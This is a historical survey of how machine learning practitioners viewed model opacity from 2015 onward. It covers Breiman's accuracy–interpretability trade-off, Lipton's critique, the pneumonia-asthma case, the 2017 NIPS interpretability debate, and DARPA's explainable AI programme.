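# How machine learning practitioners' attitudes toward model opacity changed, 2015 to 2026

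## What opacity means and what practitioners believed in the mid-2010s

A machine learning model is opaque when people cannot readily follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Interpretability, the opposite of opacity, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. Practitioners, meaning everyone who builds or studies machine learning models for a living, commonly call opaque models black boxes and have long disagreed about how much opacity matters. The disagreement sharpened from about 2015, as neural networks grew more capable and lenders, hospitals and courts came to rely on statistical predictions about individual people. It later spread to large language models.

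### How a trained model differs from a written program

A programmer who writes a loan-approval program by hand chooses each condition, so if the program rejects applicants whose debts exceed half their income, that condition appears in the code. Machine learning uses training instead of handwritten rules. In supervised learning, the dominant form in the mid-2010s, a developer supplies many examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody chooses the individual numbers. Afterward, the developer tests the model on examples that were not used in training.

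Practitioners call a trained model inherently interpretable when its form is simple enough for a person to read directly. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Interpretability* (2017), a research report for companies adopting machine learning, gives the example of a lender that knows each applicant's income and loan amount. The lender's model multiplies income by a number A and the loan amount by a number B, then adds the results to estimate the probability of repayment. If A is positive, a higher income raises the estimate, whatever the size of the loan. The lender can check this by looking at A, and can tell a rejected applicant how much less to borrow to qualify.

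A neural network also consists of numbers, called weights, but they can't be read this way. The network takes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and feeds the results into another layer of sums, often many times over. How one weight affects the output depends on the other weights and on the particular input. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs gives the example of a much smaller nonlinear model, which predicts corn yield from a position in a field. In that model, whether moving west raises the yield depends on how far north the farmer is standing. An image-recognition network applies far more transformations of this sort, starting from single pixels that mean nothing on their own. An engineer can print every weight and repeat every multiplication and still have no short explanation that a loan officer or a doctor would recognise as a reason for the output.

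A weight also doesn't have to correspond to a good reason. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Asthmatic patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive, and the usual accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem.

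Opacity can also have causes outside the model. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states; technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code; and the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they must run to be useful. A disclosure law could end the secrecy, and an expert witness could explain the code to a court, but neither would help an engineer who has the whole model and still cannot follow it. Practitioners mostly argue about the third kind, because they usually have the access and the training.

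### What would count as understanding a model

Earlier work in artificial intelligence had set the expectation that a program could explain its reasoning. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections by applying if-then rules that its developers had collected from experts. Under one rule, a spherical organism with a negative Gram stain was probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a physician could question the program. When MYCIN asked for information, the physician could type WHY, and the program printed in English the rule it was trying to apply, showing which conditions it had established and which remained. Typing HOW displayed the rules used to reach an earlier conclusion, or a reminder that the physician had supplied the fact. The program recorded every rule it tried,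 so its explanations showed the steps it had actually taken.

A program could show every step of its reasoning without giving the justification for those steps. Clancey found this when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

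With neural networks, even the steps were no longer readable, and researchers responded with a wide range of techniques that they described as interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers made this claim without defining the word. After surveying the literature, Lipton concluded that researchers did not share an unwritten definition, and that the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". Some researchers wanted interpretability for the sake of trust, and others wanted it to find causes, check for discrimination or give a human decision-maker more information. A technique that serves one of these aims may not serve another. Even the meaning of trust is unclear. If it means confidence that a model will predict well, an accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

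Lipton's remedy was to separate transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it comes at several levels:

- *Simulatability*: a person could work through the model's entire calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model they can prove that training converges on a unique solution. For deep neural networks they could not.

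A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published a technique that fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. It produces a feature attribution, which is a number for each input's share in the output.

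The post-hoc approach is attractive because the developer keeps the original model and so gives up no accuracy. The risk is that the explanation may not reflect how the model computed its output. Lipton noted that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, and warned that a method tuned to satisfy its audience might produce plausible but misleading explanations. People give such explanations too. Admissions officers, for example, have cited an applicant's "leadership" to justify decisions that concealed discrimination. Human explanations of human choices may be post-hoc in general, so it is awkward to present human decision-makers as the interpretable alternative.

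These distinctions also cast doubt on the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Nobody can simulate a linear model with many thousands of inputs. A linear model's weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. A compact neural network might be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree. Lipton asked that anyone claiming interpretability define the term and, for post-hoc methods, show evidence that the explanation achieves its stated aim. Two years later, Lipton's revised *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) still reported that few papers said precisely what interpretability meant or how their proposed solution was useful.

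### The supposed price of interpretability

Despite this confusion over meaning, practitioners held a firmer belief that more interpretable models are less accurate. The classic statement of this belief is *Statistical Modeling* (2001) by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant. The article divides statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a form for the process that generated the data, for example that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They then estimate the weights and interpret them as facts about nature. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman placed 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and thought it had led them to questionable conclusions because they seldom checked how well their models predicted.

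One argument against data models was that a readable model may be only one of many that fit the data about equally well. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and often many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each gives a different account of which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same incident.

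The other part was the Occam dilemma, Breiman's term for the idea that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. Breiman gave decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of perhaps a hundred randomly varied trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition data set, the forest misclassified 3.4% of test cases and the single tree 12.4%. On a diabetes data set, the gap was much smaller, 24.2% against 25.3%.

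Breiman graded interpretability by his own judgement, and the error rates compare forests with trees grown by one particular method. Those trees had higher error rates, sometimes much higher, but the comparison doesn't rule out that another simple model could have matched the forests. Rudin (2025) has since rejected the dilemma, with the benefit of modern computing, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

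Breiman's own position was subtler than the slogan others took from it. He wrote, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," and tried to show that a black box can supply such information. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, a standard readable model. Breiman then scrambled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much the forest's error rose. The test picked out two variables that had not ranked as important in the regression. When he reran the regression on one of them alone, its error rate fell to 15.7%, from 17.4% with all nineteen variables. The scrambling test, a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's later vocabulary, had led to a simple model that was more accurate.

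The journal printed replies from other statisticians, and some objected strongly. Bruce Hoadley worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company whose clients insisted on interpretable models and where some products needed approval from lawyers and regulators. Hoadley denied that interpretability reduced accuracy. On one data set, a large scorecard, essentially a table of points for each characteristic of a borrower, had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights, though Hoadley did not claim that this would hold for every data set. D. R. Cox, a British statistician, accepted black-box prediction for tasks like short-term economic forecasting, where the future resembles the data. But Cox thought that predicting what would happen under conditions absent from the data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used X-rays 10% less often, was hazardous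 without some understanding of the underlying process.

Breiman conceded much of Cox's point about unfamiliar conditions but very little of Hoadley's. He considered the Fair, Isaac method an exception and interpretability "a secondary goal that can be finessed".

By 2017 the trade-off was a standard idea. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs told its corporate subscribers about a "fundamental tension between accuracy and interpretability", and recommended newer interpretable models that sacrificed little accuracy, with post-hoc tools for other models. Lipton also cautioned against giving up predictive power just to appease institutions that distrust new methods. These passages are good evidence that the idea was familiar, but they are weak evidence of how many practitioners believed it or how strongly.

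### How an attitude can be observed

Evidence about practitioners' attitudes comes from surveys and interviews, daily practice, what funders pay for, and public argument, and each source has its own weakness. Calling interpretability important on a questionnaire takes no effort, and given the confusion about the term that Lipton described, two people who give the same answer may want quite different things. Daily practice takes more effort and so is in one way better evidence, but it also reflects deadlines, managers and the law. For example, Fair, Isaac cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression in its credit models, but given what Hoadley wrote about clients and regulators, that choice is weak evidence of what its modellers would have chosen on their own.

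Funding, such as the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, reflects the funder's priorities, and researchers have a strong incentive to describe their existing interests in the funder's terms. Public arguments give the fullest reasons, but they come from people who are defending a position and trying to persuade an audience.

The same person's attitude can therefore look quite different depending on the kind of evidence used. Breiman described a computer scientist who managed portfolios using large neural networks. When Breiman asked how clients reacted, the computer scientist replied that the firm fitted simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed those to the clients, adding, "Keeps them happy!" An observer at the client meetings would have concluded that the firm valued explanation, even though its trading system was a black box. We can't know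 how the computer scientist would have answered a survey.

Practitioners who ship models without thinking much about opacity rarely appear in the studies or the public debates. Neither Breiman's figure of 98% nor Brad Efron's reply that the prediction culture around Stanford was "a lot bigger than 2%" came from a count. Later researchers did count, but mostly among people who had agreed to answer, and practitioners who care about interpretability are more likely to spend an hour discussing it than those who never think about it. The public debates draw on an even narrower group, largely well-known researchers invited for their distinctive views.

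## The 2017 conference debate on whether interpretability is necessary

On 7 December 2017, four researchers debated whether machine learning needs interpretability. They spoke in Long Beach, California, at Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), the field's largest annual conference. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard of Microsoft argued that interpretability is necessary. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argued against them.

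The debate was part of a symposium on interpretable machine learning, for which Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017) list 25 papers in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The five organisers, who included Caruana and Simard, openly favoured interpretability. In the symposium's NIPS abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they wrote that ordinary black-box models were unsuitable for self-driving cars because engineers need ways to understand rare but serious mistakes. But they also invited papers against interpretability, and chose a moderated debate so that each side could make its case and take questions.

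### LeCun's argument from testing

LeCun argued that thorough testing is what makes a model trustworthy, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands because trials have shown them to be safe and effective. People took aspirin for decades before researchers worked out, around 1970, how it relieves pain. Trials run in stages, starting with animals, and researchers stop them early if too many patients die or the drug is clearly succeeding. On this view, if a model has passed tests of that kind, explaining how it works adds little to the case for using it. LeCun said that, given the choice, he would take good prediction over good interpretability.

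Caruana replied that the tests can be faulty, and that people may notice the fault only if they can read the model. His example was a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. LeCun conceded only that people must test carefully. Simard and Weinberger also spoke, but statisticians later argued online about the exchange between LeCun and Caruana.

### The pneumonia models

Caruana had worked on the case as a graduate student in the mid-1990s, when he trained neural networks for a project on cost-effective health care. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. The neural networks were its most accurate models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance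 that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. They had also trained a rule-based model, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule was misleading because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk.

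Nobody caught the neural network making this mistake, but the researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern. They could probably have corrected for asthma once they knew about it. They worried more about patterns the rule-based model had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women with pneumonia. If these women also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as low risk, and nobody would know to correct it. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could read its weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive, or set it to zero.

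In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model they hoped would be both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve. It scores a patient by adding the value from the curve for age, the value from the curve for blood pressure, and so on. The paper's version, called a GA2M, also includes terms for selected pairs of inputs, which a person can view as a coloured grid. A doctor can inspect any term and change it without affecting the others.

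The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each. Caruana and colleagues compared five kinds of model:

| Model | Can a person read it directly? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Generalized additive model | Yes | 0.854 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 |

The most accurate model was interpretable, contrary to the belief that interpretability reduces accuracy. However, the margins are small, and the comparison did not include a neural network. Logistic regression also scored surprisingly far above the 0.77 reported for the 1990s. The large gap between it and the neural networks at that time may have been partly due to how researchers prepared the data or built the models.

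In a 2018 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana still said that the most accurate models were usually the least intelligible. He thought this trade-off limited how accurate a model hospitals could safely use.

The GA2M learned that asthma lowers risk, just as the earlier models had. It also gave lower risks to patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. Its risk estimates jumped at round-numbered ages, and Caruana (2022) says such jumps almost always come from human behaviour and policy, such as doctors treating patients differently after a certain birthday. Caruana also points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals already give, because asthma patients do die less often under that care. The same model is wrong for a doctor deciding what care to give, who needs to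 know what would happen if the care changed.

### Why the usual test misses the error

An example with invented numbers shows why testing on held-out data (records set aside before training) would not have exposed the asthma problem.

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 20,000 without. It sent everyone with asthma to intensive care, and 5% of them died. The other patients received ordinary care, and 10% died. A developer trains a model on a random half of the records, and the model estimates the risk of death at 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. The death rates in the held-out half are also 5% and 10%, so the model's estimates are exactly right for both groups, and they would still be right if the hospital had ten times as many records.

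The hospital now starts sending low-risk patients home. Suppose 20% of the asthma patients would die without intensive care. Then 200 of the next 1,000 asthma patients will die instead of 50. Testing on the held-out data could not have revealed this danger, because every asthma patient in it had been in intensive care.

A drug trial would have done better because it is an experiment in which researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then compare what happens. In an equivalent trial of the pneumonia model, its predictions would determine who goes home, and the deaths among asthma patients would soon show that something was wrong. People would therefore catch the error if they applied LeCun's standard in full. But that standard is far more demanding than the held-out test that developers ordinarily relied on, and with a model like this one, patients would die before anyone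 discovered what a doctor could have seen by reading a list of weights.

In slides from August 2017, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on its test data, and asked whether it was safe to use. He answered no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. The pneumonia case does not support so strict a requirement. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the misleading pattern had involved an obscure blood measurement, they might have read its weight and seen nothing strange. An experiment could catch that kind of error too, if it affected enough patients.

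Readability also does not stop a model from learning misleading patterns, as the logistic regression had shown. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the same symposium, Lipton (2017) complained that people blamed the opacity of neural networks for problems that all supervised learning shares. A linear model, for example, cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence either.

### Whether people can explain themselves

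Other prominent researchers argued against demanding explanations on different grounds, saying that people cannot reliably explain their own decisions. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told an audience in Sydney in June 2017 that psychologists have found people often decide first and produce an explanation only when asked, so the explanation may not be the true one. He said machine learning could end up working the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another trained to produce explanations for them.

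Norvig gave the example of a rejected loan applicant who is told that the collateral was too small. The applicant cannot tell from this explanation whether that was the real reason or whether the lender objected to the applicant's skin colour. Norvig thought people could detect such bias more reliably by looking at many decisions together. He still considered explanations good to have, as long as there were other checks.

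This sort of check could have worked on the pneumonia network. Anyone who averaged its scores for patients with asthma would have seen that they were low, without understanding the network. But that person would have had to think to check asthma, chest pain, heart disease and every other condition that might matter. With a readable model, doctors can read the full list of terms, including ones they would not have thought to check.

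Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, went further than Norvig. In an interview that *Wired* published in December 2018, he said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that companies explain how their AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do either. Employers hire partly on gut feeling, and if asked for reasons they have to make up a story. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has learned perhaps a billion numbers, and Hinton argued that if a few simple rules could do the job, programmers would have written them long ago. He wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance, using experiments to find out whether they were biased or likely to kill fewer people than a human would.

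In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton posted a thought experiment on Twitter. A cancer patient has to choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

Most people would probably not want to ban the AI surgeon, but the example assumes that everyone knows the cure rates and that they will hold for the next patient, which Caruana disputed. The 90% is strong evidence if it comes from operations that the AI surgeon has performed on similar patients. If a developer calculated it from human surgeons' records, it could be wrong in the same way as the pneumonia model's estimates. Hinton was also asking about a legal ban, and someone could oppose one and still think that a hospital should prefer a readable model where a good one exists.

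Lipton had already answered the claim that people can't explain their actions in his symposium paper. He doubted that anyone who makes this claim really stops asking other people for reasons. As an example, he noted that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to lead to a trip to California. Lipton accepted that people lie and that their explanations are incomplete, but he argued that people and simple models are interpretable in nearly opposite ways. A person can explain an action using knowledge of how the world works, but nobody can read the person's brain as a short formula. A linear model is a short formula with no knowledge of the world. Norvig and Hinton gave good reasons to distrust a single explanation, whether from a person or a machine, but they did not show that explanations are worthless, and Norvig did not claim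 that they were.

### The argument over alchemy

By the time of the debate, people at the conference had already spent days arguing about a different question, whether researchers understood why their methods worked. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht, a professor at Berkeley, had won the conference's test-of-time award for a paper from ten years earlier. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists discovered medicines and ways to make glass while holding false theories about why their methods worked. Rahimi thought that machine learning was in a similar state, although its systems were starting to affect health care and elections. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he wanted to live in a society whose systems rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

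One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values passing between a network's layers during training. It worked very well, and researchers used it widely without knowing why it worked.

LeCun replied on Facebook by the next day. In *Yann Lecun's comment of Ali Rahimi's speech*, LeCun (2017) wrote, "It's insulting, yes. But never mind that: It's wrong!" He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have become important in practice.

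LeCun also resented that, during his own career, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite plenty of evidence that they worked. They had turned to methods with better mathematical guarantees because nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would converge on a good solution. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after knowingly dropping them somewhere else. He feared that Rahimi's attitude could lead the field to repeat the mistake. He did not object to understanding as such, and he invited Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning instead of complaining that others had not.

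The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. In a follow-up post, *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi mainly wanted better experiments, controlled like those physicists run, rather than more mathematical theory. They had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, and they did not want the field to slow down. Recht also corrected one of the talk's examples of unstable training, which came from a software bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and caused a division by zero. A colleague had questioned another example because one of its values seemed extreme, so Rahimi and Recht reran it with a much milder value and saw similar behaviour.

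According to Synced, LeCun agreed that simple theorems would be good to have but doubted that any existed for neural networks. Physicists have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity either. LeCun's main position did not change. In a *Science* article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2018), he worried that too much effort on core understanding could slow innovation and discourage companies from adopting AI. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said. Recht answered in the same article that the field needed both careful and adventurous research.

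Rahimi and Recht asked whether researchers understand their methods, such as why batch normalisation helps and when it will fail, while Caruana asked whether anyone understands a particular trained model, such as what it has learned about asthma. People can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the other. Statisticians understand logistic regression thoroughly and can prove how its training behaves, yet the logistic regression in the pneumonia project still learned that asthma protects patients. An engineer might also work out what one network has learned without a general theory of why training produced it. Recht too separated the questions, listing interpretability with ethics, fairness and safety as work that was distinct from what he and Rahimi were calling for, and equally important.

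Many people who followed the dispute over Rahimi's talk and the interpretability debate did not separate the two. Synced described Rahimi's concern as the black box problem. *My NIPS write up*, by datapythonista, a data scientist who attended, treated the talk and the debate as the same choice between understanding what you do and simply minimising errors. LeCun's arguments encouraged this, since in both cases he put performance first and thought understanding could come later.

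The confusion makes it harder to tell what the audience thought about opacity. Abel (2017) writes in *NIPS 2017 Notes* that most of the people he talked to supported Rahimi, and that a few objected that deep learning works too well for the criticism to hold. This is only one attendee's impression. It also concerns rigour in research rather than opacity, so a researcher could have agreed fully with Rahimi's talk and still voted with LeCun and Weinberger.

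### Growing interest in interpretability

The conference programmes give clearer evidence that interpretability was attracting more attention. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* in 2016, where Lipton presented his criticism of the term "interpretability", and another in 2017. The organisers wrote that black boxes, however accurate, offered "little comfort to decision makers". They thought people would not adopt or trust predictions in critical applications unless the models were both interpretable and accurate.

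Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google Brain who sat on the 2017 workshop's panel, told Axios for *The biggest AI stories of 2017* (2017) that the year's most welcome trend was "overwhelming interest" in the subject. She said that ICML had hosted its first tutorial on interpretability that year and two related workshops. NIPS had held a symposium, two workshops and a couple of talks in the main programme in December, and a large computer vision conference was planning tutorials for 2018.

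Greydanus (2017), a researcher who was at NIPS, put the audience for the interpretability symposium at more than 3,000. That was a large share of the conference, but the conference was also growing quickly. Abel's notes give 8,000 registrations, up from 5,000 a year earlier. Other sessions ran at the same time, and Abel went to one on reinforcement learning. The people who chose the interpretability symposium were presumably more interested in the subject than those who went elsewhere, though the famous speakers must have drawn some of them. Datapythonista remarked on how excited people were to see the "celebrities" on the stage.

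Lipton thought that interest in interpretability had outpaced careful thinking about it. The title of his symposium paper, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, comes from an imaginary researcher who says that doctors will refuse a neural network's diagnosis unless it comes with an explanation. Lipton had heard versions of this remark at conferences everywhere, but few of the people who made it had asked doctors what they wanted. He again criticized loose claims of interpretability, some of which rested only on an attractive picture. He partly blamed incentives, since researchers build careers on technical work, and machine learning conferences would publish a new algorithm presented as interpretable but seldom a paper that questioned what "interpretable" meant.

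Greydanus also thought interpretability had been a central issue at the conference, citing Rahimi's talk, companies' efforts to use AI on practical problems, and several new government grants for interpretability research. He had a stake in the grants because he was working on DARPA's explainable AI project.

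## The US defence programme on explainable AI, 2015 to 2021

In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began planning the explainable AI programme that Greydanus worked on. The agency spent a year surveying researchers and called for proposals in August 2016. From May 2017 until 2021 it paid twelve teams to study how machine learning systems could explain their outputs to the people who use them. David Gunning created the programme and ran it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over.

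### Why the military wanted explanations

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described two kinds of user who must decide when to rely on a machine. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches video and other data and recommends items for a closer look. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the software can become less accurate as new data differs more from its training data. The analyst has to choose which items to pursue and which to cite as evidence in a report. The other user is an operator who tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides which missions to give it. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers expected, and the military may want to use the system for missions that nobody planned.

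LeCun's argument that thorough testing makes a model trustworthy is hard to apply to the drone operator, because nobody has test results for an unplanned mission. The operator has to predict what the drone will do, and knowing something about how it makes decisions might help.

DARPA wanted users to "appropriately trust" AI systems, which means relying on them when they are right and not when they are wrong, rather than simply trusting them more. In an invented example, software recommends 100 items to an analyst, of which 70 are genuine and 30 are false alarms. The analyst can't tell them apart and pursues 50 at random, so about 35 are genuine. If the software adds a persuasive explanation to every item, the analyst may pursue 90, of which about 63 are genuine. The analyst now trusts the software more, but about 30% of the items pursued are still false alarms. Useful explanations might show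 that the software had reacted to a shadow in 25 of the false alarms. The analyst could then drop those 25 and pursue the other 75, of which 70 are genuine.

The agency also wanted the military to use more AI. It argued in its budget request to Congress, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), that developers, users and senior leaders would not feel confident enough to deploy AI systems that could not provide explanations. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) quoted a report which found that commanders saw benefits in autonomy but also voiced "significant concerns". Caruana had wanted readable models partly so that hospitals could refuse to use a dangerous one. DARPA's budget officials presented explanation mainly as a way to get systems into service, though an operator who understood a drone's weaknesses could also decide not to fly it.

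### The three technical approaches

DARPA assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain. It labelled its charts of this trade-off "notional", meaning that they illustrated the idea and did not plot measurements. The agency hoped to give future developers a range of techniques, some for jobs that need the highest accuracy and some for jobs where explanation matters more. It suggested three approaches.

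*Deep explanation* means changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it produces explanations along with its outputs. Researchers can, for example, train a second network to write captions that justify the first network's answers. Gunning's progress report *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) showed a system that identified a downy woodpecker and explained that the bird was black and white with a red spot on its crown. The description fits a downy woodpecker, but it doesn't show that the first network used the red spot. A captioning network that has learned how people describe woodpeckers could produce the same sentence even if the first network had relied on the tree in the background.

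*Interpretable models* include short lists of if-then rules and diagrams of causes and effects. DARPA wanted to fund them even if their performance was "less than optimal".

*Model induction* means fitting a simpler model to a black box's behaviour, as Ribeiro and colleagues had done earlier in 2016. DARPA also suggested that such techniques might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Lipton had warned against such explanations in the same year.

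The call also required each development team to build an interface that presented the explanations to users, and to include specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. Gunning and Aha, in their 2019 overview *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because of this focus on users. It was interested in what people understand, and so in the psychology of explanation.

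### The teams

DARPA chose eleven development teams. Five worked on data analytics, three on autonomy, and three on both.

| Lead organisation | Main idea | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Train networks to justify the outputs of other networks | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiment on a trained network to build a causal model of it | Both |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Break scenes and tasks into graphs of their parts | Both |
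| Oregon State University | Build game-playing programs with marked decision points | Autonomy |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Establish shared terms between a simulated drone and its operator | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Explain systems that learn by trial and error | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Show the parts of an image or video that support an answer | Analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Match parts of a network to concepts such as "wheel" | Analytics |
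| University of Texas at Dallas | Use probabilistic logic models that people can inspect | Analytics |
| Texas A&M University | Train simple models to mimic complex ones | Analytics |
| Rutgers University | Explain by choosing examples from the training data | Analytics |

Some teams examined the network's internals more closely than others. Raytheon BBN's team looked for individual units that responded to recognisable things, so that an explanation could list the two wheels and handlebars that led the system to label an object a bicycle. Charles River Analytics took a more experimental approach, adding concepts to the input and removing them to see how each affected the output.

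Most of the effort went into making neural networks explainable rather than replacing them. Gunning listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation, and Texas A&M's simple models were meant to interpret deep ones. The Dallas team's logic models were the clearest alternative to deep learning. Neural networks had become so prominent that DARPA would have found them hard to ignore, but its choice of teams suited practitioners who wanted to keep their networks and add explanations.

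A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied explanation itself. Its psychologists reviewed earlier research and described what should happen when an explanation works. The user receives the explanation and forms a mental model, or an understanding of how the system behaves. A more accurate mental model should help the user perform the task and learn when to rely on the system. Researchers can test each step separately, and an explanation may succeed at one step but fail at the next.

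DARPA had also asked for a computational version of this theory, a program that would predict how well a given explanation would work. A reliable program would have let developers compare explanations without recruiting people each time. The psychologists never produced one. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) call the task "a bridge too far" in the programme's retrospective, although they credit the team's descriptive account with improving the user studies.

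### How the Naval Research Laboratory planned to evaluate the systems

The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme for the government, gave the teams a template for their experiments. As Gunning and Aha describe it, people would perform a task under four conditions:

- with the explainable system, but with its explanations switched off;
- with the same system and full explanations;
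- with the same system and only part of each explanation;
- with a leading system that had no ability to explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, because the underlying model is the same. Partial explanations help researchers identify which part matters. The last condition lets them test whether users would do better with an ordinary black box, since a team might have made its model less accurate to make it easier to explain.

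The template also included separate measures of success: whether users liked an explanation, could predict what the system would do, performed the task better and relied on the system at the right times. A study that measured only satisfaction would not have shown whether an explanation helped the analyst or only persuaded them.

DARPA had planned to have teams compete on common test problems after the first eighteen months. It dropped this plan because, according to Gunning and colleagues, trying many approaches across a wide range of problems had come to seem more valuable. That may have been sensible, since a method for explaining drone flights has little in common with one for explaining chest X-rays, but as a result the programme's results don't show which of its three approaches worked best. In the final year, the laboratory instead scored the quality of each team's user study, including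 its choice of task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. A team could therefore score highly whatever its study found about its explanations.

### What the user studies found

The teams tested their systems on about 12,700 people. This was unusual in the field, and Lipton had complained that researchers seldom asked users anything. Researchers supervised about 1,900 participants, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did the experiments alone, many of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Their results can show whether an explanation makes sense to an ordinary person, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence analysts and drone operators, who have years of training and much more at stake.

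Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarised the programme's lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was difficult enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse. A developer who asked customers whether they liked the explanations would therefore get favourable answers even where the explanations had no effect on performance or reduced it.

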